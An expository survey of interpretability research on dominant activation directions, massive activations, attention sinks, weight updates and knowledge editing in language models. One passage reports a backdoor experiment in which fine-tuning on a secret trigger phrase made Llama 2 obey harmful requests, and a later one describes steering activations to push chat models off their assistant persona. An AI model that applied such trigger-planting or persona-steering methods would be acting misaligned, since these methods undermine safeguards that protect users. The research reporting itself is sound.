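# Dominant directions in language model activations and weight updates, and what they reveal about stored knowledge

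## Activations, weight updates and their principal directions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its weights are matrices that hold what the model has learned. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed afterward. Its activations are vectors that the network computes anew for each text it processes. Most of the variation in a set of activations lies along a few directions. When further training changes a weight matrix, the change is also much stronger in some directions than in others.

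This matters most to people who want to correct or delete a single piece of knowledge, such as an outdated fact or a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, without changing anything else. If a change to the weights acts mainly along one direction, many inputs may share that direction, and the change will disturb all of them. The direction may instead be specific to the knowledge they want to edit, or the change may be large along it for reasons that have little to do with content. Telling these cases apart takes some linear algebra and a rough picture of the transformer, the standard design for language models.

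### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts out as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the token's residual stream. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea. Later layers can use what earlier layers added to the stream, and they seem to do so through few directions. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that layers in two language models pass features to one another through low-rank subspaces of the stream.

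Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, by adding to each token's stream a weighted mixture of transformed vectors from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, treats every token separately. It multiplies the token's vector h by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

h ← h + W_out σ(W_in h)

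MLPs make up about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row of an MLP's first matrix acts as a detector for some pattern in the text, and that the matching column of the second matrix is what the MLP adds to the stream when the pattern occurs. To test this, they sampled 160 detectors from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every detector, such as text that ends in a time range or text about television shows.

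Single detectors rarely settle the output, though. In the same study a typical input switched on between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 detectors in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched the top prediction of none of them. That is a reason to treat the whole hidden vector σ(W_in h) as the address of a memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) does this. It models the second matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972, in which W maps a key vector k to a value vector v = Wk. (So "key" has two meanings in this literature. Geva and colleagues use it for a row of the first matrix; from here on it means the vector that enters the second.) If all keys were orthogonal and of length one, the matrix

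W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

would return every value exactly, since kᵢᵀkⱼ is zero for any two different keys. When keys overlap, looking up one value brings in part of the others. How much they overlap, and along which directions, is something one can measure.

### Variance, second moments and the SVD

Take a set of N activations a₁, …, a_N from one point in the network, and a direction, meaning a vector u of length one. The energy along u is the average of (u·a)² over the set. The variance along u is the average squared distance of u·a from its mean. Both follow from two objects, the mean activation μ and the second-moment matrix

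C = (1/N) Σₜ aₜaₜᵀ

The energy along u is uᵀCu, and the variance is uᵀ(C − μμᵀ)u. The first centred principal component, PC1, is the direction with the most variance. PC2 is the direction with the most variance among those orthogonal to PC1, and so on. The uncentred components are defined the same way, but with energy instead of variance, so the mean is not subtracted.

Subtracting the mean can completely change which directions rank highest. If every activation contains the same large offset, the first uncentred component points roughly along that offset, even though the activations don't vary in that direction. Centring removes the offset. Centred and uncentred directions are easily confused, as in *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), a method for editing facts. It collects the keys of 10,000 named entities, finds their top directions without subtracting the mean, and removes these directions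 from a key before editing with it. The paper justifies this by saying that such directions vary little from one entity to the next. That is true only where the energy comes mostly from a common offset. A direction along which entities differ widely would also rank near the top, and the procedure would remove it too.

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, does a similar job for any matrix M. It writes M as a sum of rank-one pieces,

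M = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0,

where the input directions vᵢ are orthogonal to one another, as are the output directions uᵢ. An input along vᵢ comes out along uᵢ, stretched by the singular value σᵢ. The squared singular values add up to the energy of the matrix, the sum of its squared entries. Put the N activations side by side as the columns of a matrix, and the uᵢ of that matrix are exactly the uncentred principal components. But one can also take the SVD of a weight matrix, or of a weight update ΔW (the weights after training minus the weights before), and then no data set enters the calculation.

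Principal components always describe a particular data set passed through a model, so they change when the texts change. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) measured this change in *RepSelect*, which presents a method for removing knowledge. They took the ten leading components of a set of texts on hazardous biology, in a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. At layer 9, these components accounted for 27.7% of the variance for those texts, but 14.7% for ordinary biology pages and 11.5% for Wikipedia articles. At the first layer, the three figures were nearly equal (18.6%, 18.5% and 16.7%), so the leading directions there describe text in general.

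The estimate of C therefore depends on the texts researchers choose. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses a sample of Wikipedia. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20 million tokens from the training mixtures of the model it studies. Directions are dominant relative to the sample used, so a result from one sample may not hold for another.

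### Why updates inherit the directions of activations

Activations and weight updates have a simple algebraic link. Consider one weight matrix W. For token t it receives the activation aₜ and produces yₜ = Waₜ. Let gₜ be the output gradient, the vector of derivatives of the training loss with respect to yₜ. The single weight in row i and column j affects only entry i of the output, where it multiplies entry j of the activation. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is therefore the sum over tokens of gₜ's entry i times aₜ's entry j. For the whole matrix,

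∇L = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ

and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by ΔW = −η Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ.

Every row of this update is a weighted sum of the input activations. The same holds after any number of steps. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the trained matrix as its starting value plus one such product for every token seen in training. This identity is exact, and its core dates from the 1960s. For a new input x, the learned part of the layer's output is a sum of past error signals, each weighted by the dot product of x with the training input that produced it. If x is orthogonal to all the layer's training inputs, training has not changed the layer's output for x. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses this fact in a method for learning tasks one after another.

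For a step on a single token with activation a, the output on another input b changes by −ηg(a·b), while the output on a itself changes by −ηg(a·a). The spillover from a to b, the change on b divided by the change on the target a, is then

(a·b) / (a·a)

The learning rate and the output gradient both cancel. Only the activations count. (The formula treats the inputs to the matrix as fixed. When training changes many layers at once, the activations that reach later layers move as well, and the formula becomes an approximation.)

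The strengths carry over along with the directions, though less exactly. Multiplying out the update gives

ΔWᵀΔW = η² Σₛ Σₜ (gₛ·gₜ) aₛaₜᵀ

If the output gradients of different tokens point in unrelated directions, the terms with s ≠ t largely cancel, leaving the second-moment matrix of the activations, with each token weighted by the squared size of its gradient. Directions that dominate the activations then also dominate the input side of the update. Sondej and colleagues checked this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found that the 50 strongest input directions of the weight gradient overlapped 65% with the 50 leading principal components of the activations. This is far more than expected by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but well short of complete overlap. The weighting probably explains part of the gap, since most tokens, as they also note, have gradients near zero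 and so contribute little.

Past activations also affect the output side of a weight update. The gradient reaches an earlier layer by passing backwards through the transposed weights of the later ones, and those weights contain sums of past activations. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) projected true gradients onto the principal components of activations and onto random subspaces, and the activation subspace consistently captured more of the gradient.

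In practice, models are seldom trained with plain gradient descent, and the choice of optimiser affects the directions and strengths of the weight updates. Adam, long the standard, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Muon, a newer method, works on the whole matrix, accumulating gradients over steps and replacing all the nonzero singular values of the result with one. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) describes both gradient descent and Muon as applying a function h to each singular value z, with h(z) = z for gradient descent and h(z) = sign(z) for exact Muon. Muon thus keeps the span of the activations but evens out the strengths of the directions. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Adam's entry-by-entry scaling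 disrupts the matrix structure of the gradient. Adam's updates can therefore leave that span.

The difference remains after training. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained the small model GPT-2 with AdamW, the common variant of Adam, and with Muon. The average stable rank of the model's matrices, which is low when one direction dominates, was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. *Uniform Spectral Growth under Factor-wise Gradient Orthogonalization in Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2026) reports a similar effect in fine-tuning, where the singular values of small add-on matrices grow at nearly the same rate under Muon.

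The weak directions that Muon amplifies evidently carry something worth learning. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (Goyal and Ramkumar, 2026) tested this on a 12-layer language model by raising only some of the singular values to one. Raising all but the few largest gave a final loss of 3.309, against 3.280 for full Muon, although the raised directions held at most 13% of the energy. Raising only the strongest did worse (3.425), even when these held 96% of the energy. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the weak directions help a model learn rare facts. They trained a model on synthetic biographies of over 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Both optimisers learned the frequent people almost perfectly, but Muon learned the rare ones much better. I would not generalise Muon's advantage to all networks, because *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry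 of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW on a small language model but lost to it on a matched image model.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose activations have three coordinates, and activations on background data, the ordinary text a model should still handle well, have the second-moment matrix C = diag(100, 1, 1). The first direction then holds 100/102, or 98%, of the energy. In the same network, fact A has the activation a = (10, 1, 0) and fact B has b = (10, 0, 1). They share the large first coordinate, and each has a small coordinate of its own.

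Now suppose someone takes one gradient step to change only the model's output on A. Since a·a = 101 and a·b = 100, the step also changes the output on B by 100/101 of the change on A.

Removing the first direction from the update leaves an input side of (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with b is zero, so there is no spillover. But its dot product with a is only 1, down from 101. To produce the same change on A, the update must be √101 (about ten) times larger in overall size. The table compares these two updates with a third that keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, as Adam does without its running averages. All three are scaled to produce a change of size one on A.

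| Update | Input direction | Size of update | Change on B | Typical change on background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | (10, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Signs only | (1, 1, 0) | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| First direction removed | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Removing the dominant direction protects B completely but does not reduce the typical change for background inputs (the last column, a root mean square), because the second coordinate is typically about as large for them as for A. If that coordinate's second moment were 0.01 instead of 1, the typical change would fall to 0.1. An edit along a minor direction is safe only to the extent that other inputs have small components in that direction. Some editing methods compromise by weighting each direction by the inverse of its second moment.

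Muon doesn't change the spillover here, because the gradient of a single fact has only one nonzero singular value. It does change the spillover when one step trains A and B together. If their output gradients are orthogonal and of length one, the combined gradient has two singular values. The larger, 14.2, corresponds to the input direction (20, 1, 1), which lies almost entirely along the coordinate A and B share. The smaller, 1, corresponds to (0, 1, −1), which distinguishes A from B, and Muon gives this direction the same strength as the first.

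Real facts can overlap almost as much. Sondej and colleagues computed the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and compared it with the gradients for other sentences. The cosine similarity reached 84% for facts about other capitals, but was about 50% for German and Spanish translations of the same sentence and only 7–10% for facts of another type, such as what water contains. These figures compare whole gradients, so they reflect similar output gradients as well as similar activations. Wang and colleagues found average angles close to 90° between the MLP vectors of 3,000 facts in another Llama model. The two results are compatible because an average over many kinds of fact can be near 90° even when some pairs are much closer. Spillover is therefore mainly a problem among facts of the same form, where an editor is also most likely to miss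 it.

The example assigns each coordinate a role in advance, but in a trained model researchers have to discover these roles. The first question is what the shared direction represents. The matrix diag(100, 1, 1) doesn't settle this, because it fits both data in which the first coordinate is 10 for every token and data in which it switches between 10 and −10 with the topic or grammar. The second question is where the model stores the specific part of a fact, and whether it uses directions that carry little variance. The third is whether an update ten times the size can stay within that part without harming other inputs that use the same directions.

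## Why a few directions dominate a model's activations

The matrix diag(100, 1, 1) in the last example does not specify how the shared first coordinate varies from token to token. In the middle layers of many language models, the coordinate along the dominant direction is small for nearly every token and very large for a few, often only the first token of the text. Such a direction can account for most of the variance while carrying almost no information about what the text says.

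### From a narrow cone to a few huge numbers

Researchers first noticed the unevenness, called anisotropy, in the angles between activations. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) credits Ethayarajh (2019) and others with finding that token vectors lie in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. A large offset common to all tokens is enough to produce such a cone, because vectors that share a large component point in nearly the same direction even if their other components differ.

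Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) then traced much of the similarity to single coordinates. In the next-to-last layer of GPT-2, a few coordinates reached values of up to 3,000 and dominated several standard measures of how alike two activations are. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, narrowed the source further to single coordinates at single tokens. For a short sentence, a middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 produces about 40,000 numbers, and at most four are massive. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. The massive values always appear in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they appear only at the first token. In Mixtral 8x7B, they also appear at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

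Massive activations differ from the "outlier features" that engineers had found earlier when compressing models. An outlier feature is a coordinate with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in the smaller LLaMA 2 model and 25 in the larger one, and no massive activations occurred in any of them.

### How a massive activation forms

The process starts in an early MLP. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's activation is about as large as the others until layer 7. That layer first normalises each token's vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor. Much of the first token's size is in coordinates with large factors, so its vector comes out larger than the others. The MLP then amplifies it further, making it hundreds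 of times larger than it was one layer before.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how an MLP can amplify one token far more than others. Many recent models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. In a few early layers, the strongest of these products all respond to the same direction, so a token whose vector lines up with that direction gets massive activations, while other tokens' activations stay in the ordinary range.

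Shi and colleagues report that, across model families, massive activations first appear at a single layer in each model. That fits LLaMA 2, where Sun and colleagues saw them appear abruptly at layer 2 or layer 4, but it doesn't fit every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that they build up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT, and in several separate steps in Falcon-2-11B.

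Once the values exist, the residual stream carries them forward because later layers only add to it. In LLaMA 2 7B they stay nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30 and shrink in the last few layers.

In between, these massive activations change how attention is distributed. An attention head scores each token up to the current one by comparing its key vector with the current token's query vector, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The model normalises the residual stream before computing the keys. For a token with massive activations, this means dividing by a huge number, which leaves all but a few entries near zero, so the key is nearly the same whatever the word is. In LLaMA 2, the scores for this key are slightly positive while many of the others are negative, so the token receives most of the weight. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

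An attention head's weights must add up to one, so when the head has no useful information to move between tokens, it can put its weight on a sink token. Sun and colleagues found that sink tokens contribute nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them, so the head in effect adds a constant. They suggest that the first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, and that punctuation suits it because it carries little meaning.

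Two experiments support the idea that massive activations make up for a missing constant. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, and it performed as well as the standard model without developing massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) report a similar case in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the vision transformer DINOv2, PC1 held 96% of the variance across image patches, compared with 4% in a version trained with a few spare tokens, called registers.

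However, Owen and colleagues tried the extra keys and values in a 1-billion-parameter Llama architecture and concluded that whether this remedy works depends on the model. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, questions the common view that massive activations are the main reason attention concentrates on sinks. It argues that massive activations and sinks work together to stop attention from mixing tokens too much.

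### Zero or the mean

Replacing massive activations with a fixed number would destroy any content they held. Sun and colleagues tried this in LLaMA 2 at the layer where the activations first appear. They set the activations either to zero or to their average over 100 other texts, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

Setting the values to zero raised the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their mean left perplexity at 5.47 and changed accuracy by 0.01 points. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm. The model therefore depends on the values being present, but not on their small variations from text to text (about 5% of the mean for the largest one). They act as a bias, a constant that the network adds regardless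 of input.

Owen and colleagues repeated the test on 18 models, this time with the beginning-of-text marker that most models expect. Setting the massive activations to their mean was almost always harmless, which supports the view that they act as constants. The effect of setting them to zero varied widely between models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5 to 26,000,000 in Mistral 7B and from 11 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4, so a model can have massive activations that it hardly uses. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break. One model, OLMo-2 7B, had no massive activations.

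### How much variance the first component holds

A constant at a few tokens still produces a lot of variance, because the other tokens lack it. Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The activations of 99 have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, and the activation of one has length 100. The energy, which is the sum of the squared lengths, is 10,099. The long vector contributes 10,000 of that, so its direction holds at least 99% of the energy. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a single token whose activation is long enough always produces one dominant singular value.

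Centring hardly changes this, because subtracting the mean can't remove an offset that only a few tokens have. The mean of the 100 vectors has a length of about 1 along the long direction, so subtracting it lowers the energy there from 10,000 to 9,900, and the share stays at 99%. The mean also points almost the same way as PC1.

Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance in activations the first principal component (PC1) explains in ten models, mostly using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In the middle layer, PC1 explained between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. They then recomputed PC1 for six of the models without the first position, and again without either the first position or special tokens, the markers that a tokeniser adds to the text.

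| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, one token per passage accounts for nearly all of the dominance. In Qwen and Pythia, leaving out that token changes little, probably because other positions also have massive activations. A result from a related model, Qwen3-8B, is consistent with this explanation: removing the 0.8% of tokens whose activations were more than five times the median length lowered PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%.

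The beginning-of-text marker also affects PC1's share of the variance. Without the marker, PC1 held only 8.8% in Gemma-2-2B. Llama without the marker behaved more like Pythia, with PC1 holding 98% of the variance, and still 91% after the first position was removed. Dropping the first token is therefore a good correction for Llama in its normal setting, but a poor one when the tokeniser omits the marker.

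PC1's share of the variance also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, PC1 accounted for 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 21% after layer 1 (counting from zero), 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. Its share stayed above 90% through layer 7, fell to 45% after layer 10 and rose to 64% after the last layer. The final normalisation then cut it to 6%. In three copies of the model with random weights, PC1 accounted for about 4–5% at every layer, so the architecture and the statistics of the text cannot produce the dominance without training.

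In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many principal components it takes to reach a given share of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number fell sharply in the middle layers, where they also found unusually large values. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, it declined gradually. The Llama result probably doesn't contradict the results above, because Li and Subramani collected activations only at selected words of a sentence, and Llama's massive activations occur at the beginning-of-text marker. Their sample probably never included them, so it is comparable to the 2.9% in the table rather than the 96.6%.

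### What a score of variance explained hides

A dominant PC1 also distorts scores used to judge other methods. Delisle and Tan examined the sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will correspond to something meaningful. They often measure an autoencoder's quality by the fraction of the activations' variance that it does not reproduce.

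Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. Let F₁ be the fraction missed along PC1 and F_rest the fraction missed in all other directions together. Errors along orthogonal directions add, so the total fraction missed is

F_total = w₁F₁ + (1 − w₁)F_rest

One large, simple direction is easy to reproduce, so F₁ is close to zero. Dropping that term and rearranging gives

F_rest / F_total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

The factor is about 3 when w₁ is 70%, about 33 when w₁ is 97%, and close to 900 in Qwen-2.5-7B, where w₁ was 99.888%. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder for that model explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. A method that reproduced only PC1 would explain 99.89%. Across the models they measured, the approximation held to within 0.2%.

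PC1 also distorts judgements about which features matter. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Their explanation is that a dictionary can build PC1 in endlessly many ways. Call PC1's direction v, and take any direction u orthogonal to it. The two features

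d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

add up to 2 cos θ · v, because the parts along u cancel. Any choice of u works, so each training run can settle on a different one. Removing d₊ alone leaves the u part of d₋ without its counterweight. That disturbs the model and makes d₊ look important, even though u has no meaning of its own.

To test a remedy, Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations, trained the autoencoder on what was left, and added PC1 back afterwards. In the affected models, the proportion of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, the share of variance outside PC1 that the autoencoder missed fell from 33% to 22%. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of features recurred with or without this change, so PC1 accounts for the instability of the top features but not of the rest.

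### Other sources of concentration

Without massive activations, the spectrum is much flatter but still uneven. Four other explanations are common, and the evidence for them differs.

The mean vector is hard to separate from massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a cosine of 0.949 between the mean and PC1, and a correlation above 0.999 between the PC1 coefficient and the activation's length. In that model, the mean, the length and PC1 largely reflect the same few tokens, those with massive activations. An offset shared by ordinary tokens is separate, and one can see it only after removing those few tokens.

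Token frequency affects the geometry. Bernas and colleagues tracked each token's input embedding across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. The correlation was weak or absent in the two EuroBERT models. But PC1 does not measure frequency in the middle layers. In Pythia-1.4B, a linear prediction from the PC1 coefficient accounted for 0.2% of the variation in log frequency, while a linear prediction from the same activations with PC1 removed accounted for 93%.

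Which directions dominate also depends on the topic of the text. The hazardous-biology components that Sondej and colleagues computed had far more variance on biology texts than on Wikipedia articles, at least in the middle of the network. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) reports a similar effect in single coordinates of Gemma-2-2B. One coordinate took its largest values at words such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" on biology questions, and another took its largest values at numbers and operators on mathematics questions.

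The last explanation is that training reinforces whatever directions are already strong. Bernas and colleagues found the leading directions of activations from the first 30% of training in ten models. They compared the gradient's energy per dimension in the subspace these directions span with its energy per dimension in an orthogonal subspace of the same size. Early in training the ratio was often 10 or more. At the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, it was 21 early in training and 2.3 in the last 30%. Bernas and colleagues describe this decline as the general pattern, but it has exceptions. At the middle layer of moderncamembert, a French model, the ratio rose from 66 to 337.

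This result is partly expected, because weight gradients inherit the directions of the input activations. Bernas and colleagues also propose a loop in which an update along the strong directions makes the next layer respond more to them, which strengthens later gradients in the same directions. The energy ratios are consistent with such a loop but don't establish it, because they would look much the same if the gradients merely inherited the activations' unevenness. A better test would be to weaken the strong directions early in training and check whether they grow back.

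### Defect or useful structure

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to correct this unevenness. One reason to correct it is that a few coordinates can dominate any comparison between activations. Another is numerical overflow. Owen and colleagues note that values in Google's Gemma 3 models exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, which produces infinities. Shi and colleagues add that a nearly fixed vector at the sink makes attention less able to adapt to the input. Masking some of the sink's strongest coordinates before attention improved their fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on all five benchmarks they report, though by less than one percentage point each. They recommend weakening sinks and advise against removing them.

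Bernas and colleagues review work suggesting that perfectly even activations can conflict with the clusters a classifier needs, and that training a model to have more uneven activations sometimes improves it. Roh and colleagues argue that extreme coordinates are specialised parts of the model. When they set the most important coordinate to zero at every layer, Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy on exam questions fell from 73% to 22%.

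That drop is weaker evidence for specialised knowledge than it looks, because the LLaMA 2 experiments showed that zeroing a massive activation can wreck a model even though the value is a constant. Setting the coordinate to its mean would be a fairer test. The two roles can also overlap. In an example from Roh and colleagues, the coordinate they rank first for biology in Gemma-2-2B was 2,048 at the beginning-of-text marker and between 130 and 147 at words such as "biology" and "Krebs". The marker accounts for most of the coordinate's variance, but its connection with biology comes from the much smaller values at those words.

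The two sides are partly describing different things. The evidence suggests that massive activations serve a useful function in an awkward form. Many models depend on the constant these activations provide, but GPT-2 did equally well when it could store the constant elsewhere. This evidence reveals little about the smaller differences between ordinary tokens, where topic and frequency show up. Testing whether a model depends on the leading directions among those tokens requires separate experiments.

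### Measuring an activation spectrum

Anyone reporting how much variance the leading directions hold should settle four things first.

- Which tokens are in the sample? Give the spectrum for all tokens, then without the first position and special tokens, and then without any token of extreme length. State the length of the passages too, because longer ones dilute the first token. In Pythia-160M, PC1 held 88% of the variance with 128-token passages and 33% with passages of 2,049 tokens.
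- Is the mean subtracted, and which tokens went into it? A mean that includes massive tokens may point mostly along them, so subtracting it from ordinary tokens adds an offset that they didn't have.
- Which layer do the activations come from? In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held 93% of the variance at the middle layer and 11% at the last one.
- Do the activations come from before or after normalisation? For questions about a weight update, take the vector that the weight matrix actually receives. In most current models, attention and the first MLP matrix receive normalised vectors, in which a massive token is no longer much longer than the others.

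## What the leading activation components encode and whether the model depends on them

A spectrum shows how large each component is, but not what it encodes. To find that out, researchers look at which inputs score high or low on a component, or they change the component and observe the effect on the output. The answer depends heavily on the texts they use. Ordinary text varies in many ways at once, and one principal component can blend several of them. If researchers instead write texts that differ in only one respect, such as whether a statement is true, PC1 will often track that difference.

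### Components of ordinary prompts

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) studied everyday prompts, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They used only the activation of each prompt's last token, which excluded the massive activations at the first token. They compared each layer with its neighbours, using a score that is close to 1 when two layers arrange the same prompts in the same way. The arrangement shifted most between layers 8 and 14 and hardly changed after layer 15. PC1 stayed nearly the same throughout, but the subspace spanned by the first three components changed sharply at layers 4 and 12, so Liu and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to PC2 and PC3.

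Researchers tested what the leading components do by removing the first one, three or ten at layer 12 while the model answered multiple-choice questions. They had centred the activations, so removing a component set its coefficient to the average over all prompts, not to zero. Without the first component (PC1), the model tended to drop introductory phrases such as "Sure! Here is the response" and answer directly. The template changed in 62% of responses, the wording changed in some other way in 21%, and 17% stayed identical. The meaning stayed the same in 87% of responses, so PC1 at this layer mostly affects the format of an answer.

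Without the first three components, the model wrote a rationale for each option and assessed whether it was valid. Removing ten components changed little more. Liu and colleagues conclude that PC2 and PC3 help the model get from a rationale to a conclusion, but the evidence for this is a single worked example, so it is better treated as a hypothesis. The same removal at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers, which suggests that layer 12 has a special role. However, the model may have kept explaining without PC2 and PC3 because it could no longer draw a conclusion, or only because it had lost a cue for when to stop.

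Fine-tuning relies most on the layers where the arrangement shifts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models on five data sets, then put back the original weights a few layers at a time and measured how much the loss rose. The less a layer resembled its neighbours before fine-tuning, the more the loss rose when they restored its original weights (rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97). In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on data that taught it to obey harmful requests containing a secret phrase. The attack succeeded 35% of the time when they trained every layer, 17.7% when they froze the five layers with the smallest shift, and 9% when they froze the five with the largest. Both experiments tested whole layers, so they do not show that the leading components carry what fine-tuning teaches.

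### Components of constructed data

In *The Geometry of Truth*, an early example of the other approach, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models sets of short statements with a fixed form, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They recorded the activation at the closing full stop. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the top two components of these activations separated the true statements from the false ones.

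Small changes to the set-up could stop the top components from separating true statements from false ones. When Marks and Tegmark recorded the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that statements ending in "China" formed one cluster whether they were true or false. The direction of separation also changed with the topic. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions agreed. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a component can follow a feature that correlates with truth only in some data sets. For example, a close association between two words, such as "Beijing" and "China", correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood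 in negated ones.

They then tested whether the models use such directions. They added a direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how much this closed the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference between the mean activations of true and false city statements closed 77% of the gap. A direction fitted to the same city statements by logistic regression closed only 13%, although it classified the Spanish statements about as accurately. A direction that classifies statements well can therefore do little to change the model's verdict. A direction computed from nonfactual text with likely or unlikely last words closed 70% of the gap but was unreliable for telling true statements from false ones, so a large effect on the output does not prove that a direction represents truth.

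*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar analysis to characters. The researchers asked three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. PC1 of these vectors ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and it ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. PC3 differed considerably between models.

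Lu and colleagues interpret PC1 as closeness to the default assistant, the character a chat model adopts when nobody assigns it a role. When they projected the default activations onto the top ten components, the assistant lay 3% from one end of the roles' range on PC1 and at least 27% from either end on the other nine. They also computed an assistant axis directly, as the mean default activation minus the mean of the fully played roles. When they pushed activations away from the assistant end of this axis, the models became more willing to take on other identities, and stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The components were nearly identical in the base version of Gemma, which had not been trained as an assistant, so the axis probably comes largely from pretraining.

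This direction has a clear meaning, but it is dominant only among role vectors. In responses to ordinary chat requests, the persona components explained 19% to 34% of the variance, and Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects content and syntax. They recommend computing the assistant axis directly rather than using PC1, because PC1 may not match the axis in every model. Even in their three models, the cosine similarity between the axis and PC1 at the middle layer could be as low as 0.71, so up to half of the axis's squared length lies outside PC1.

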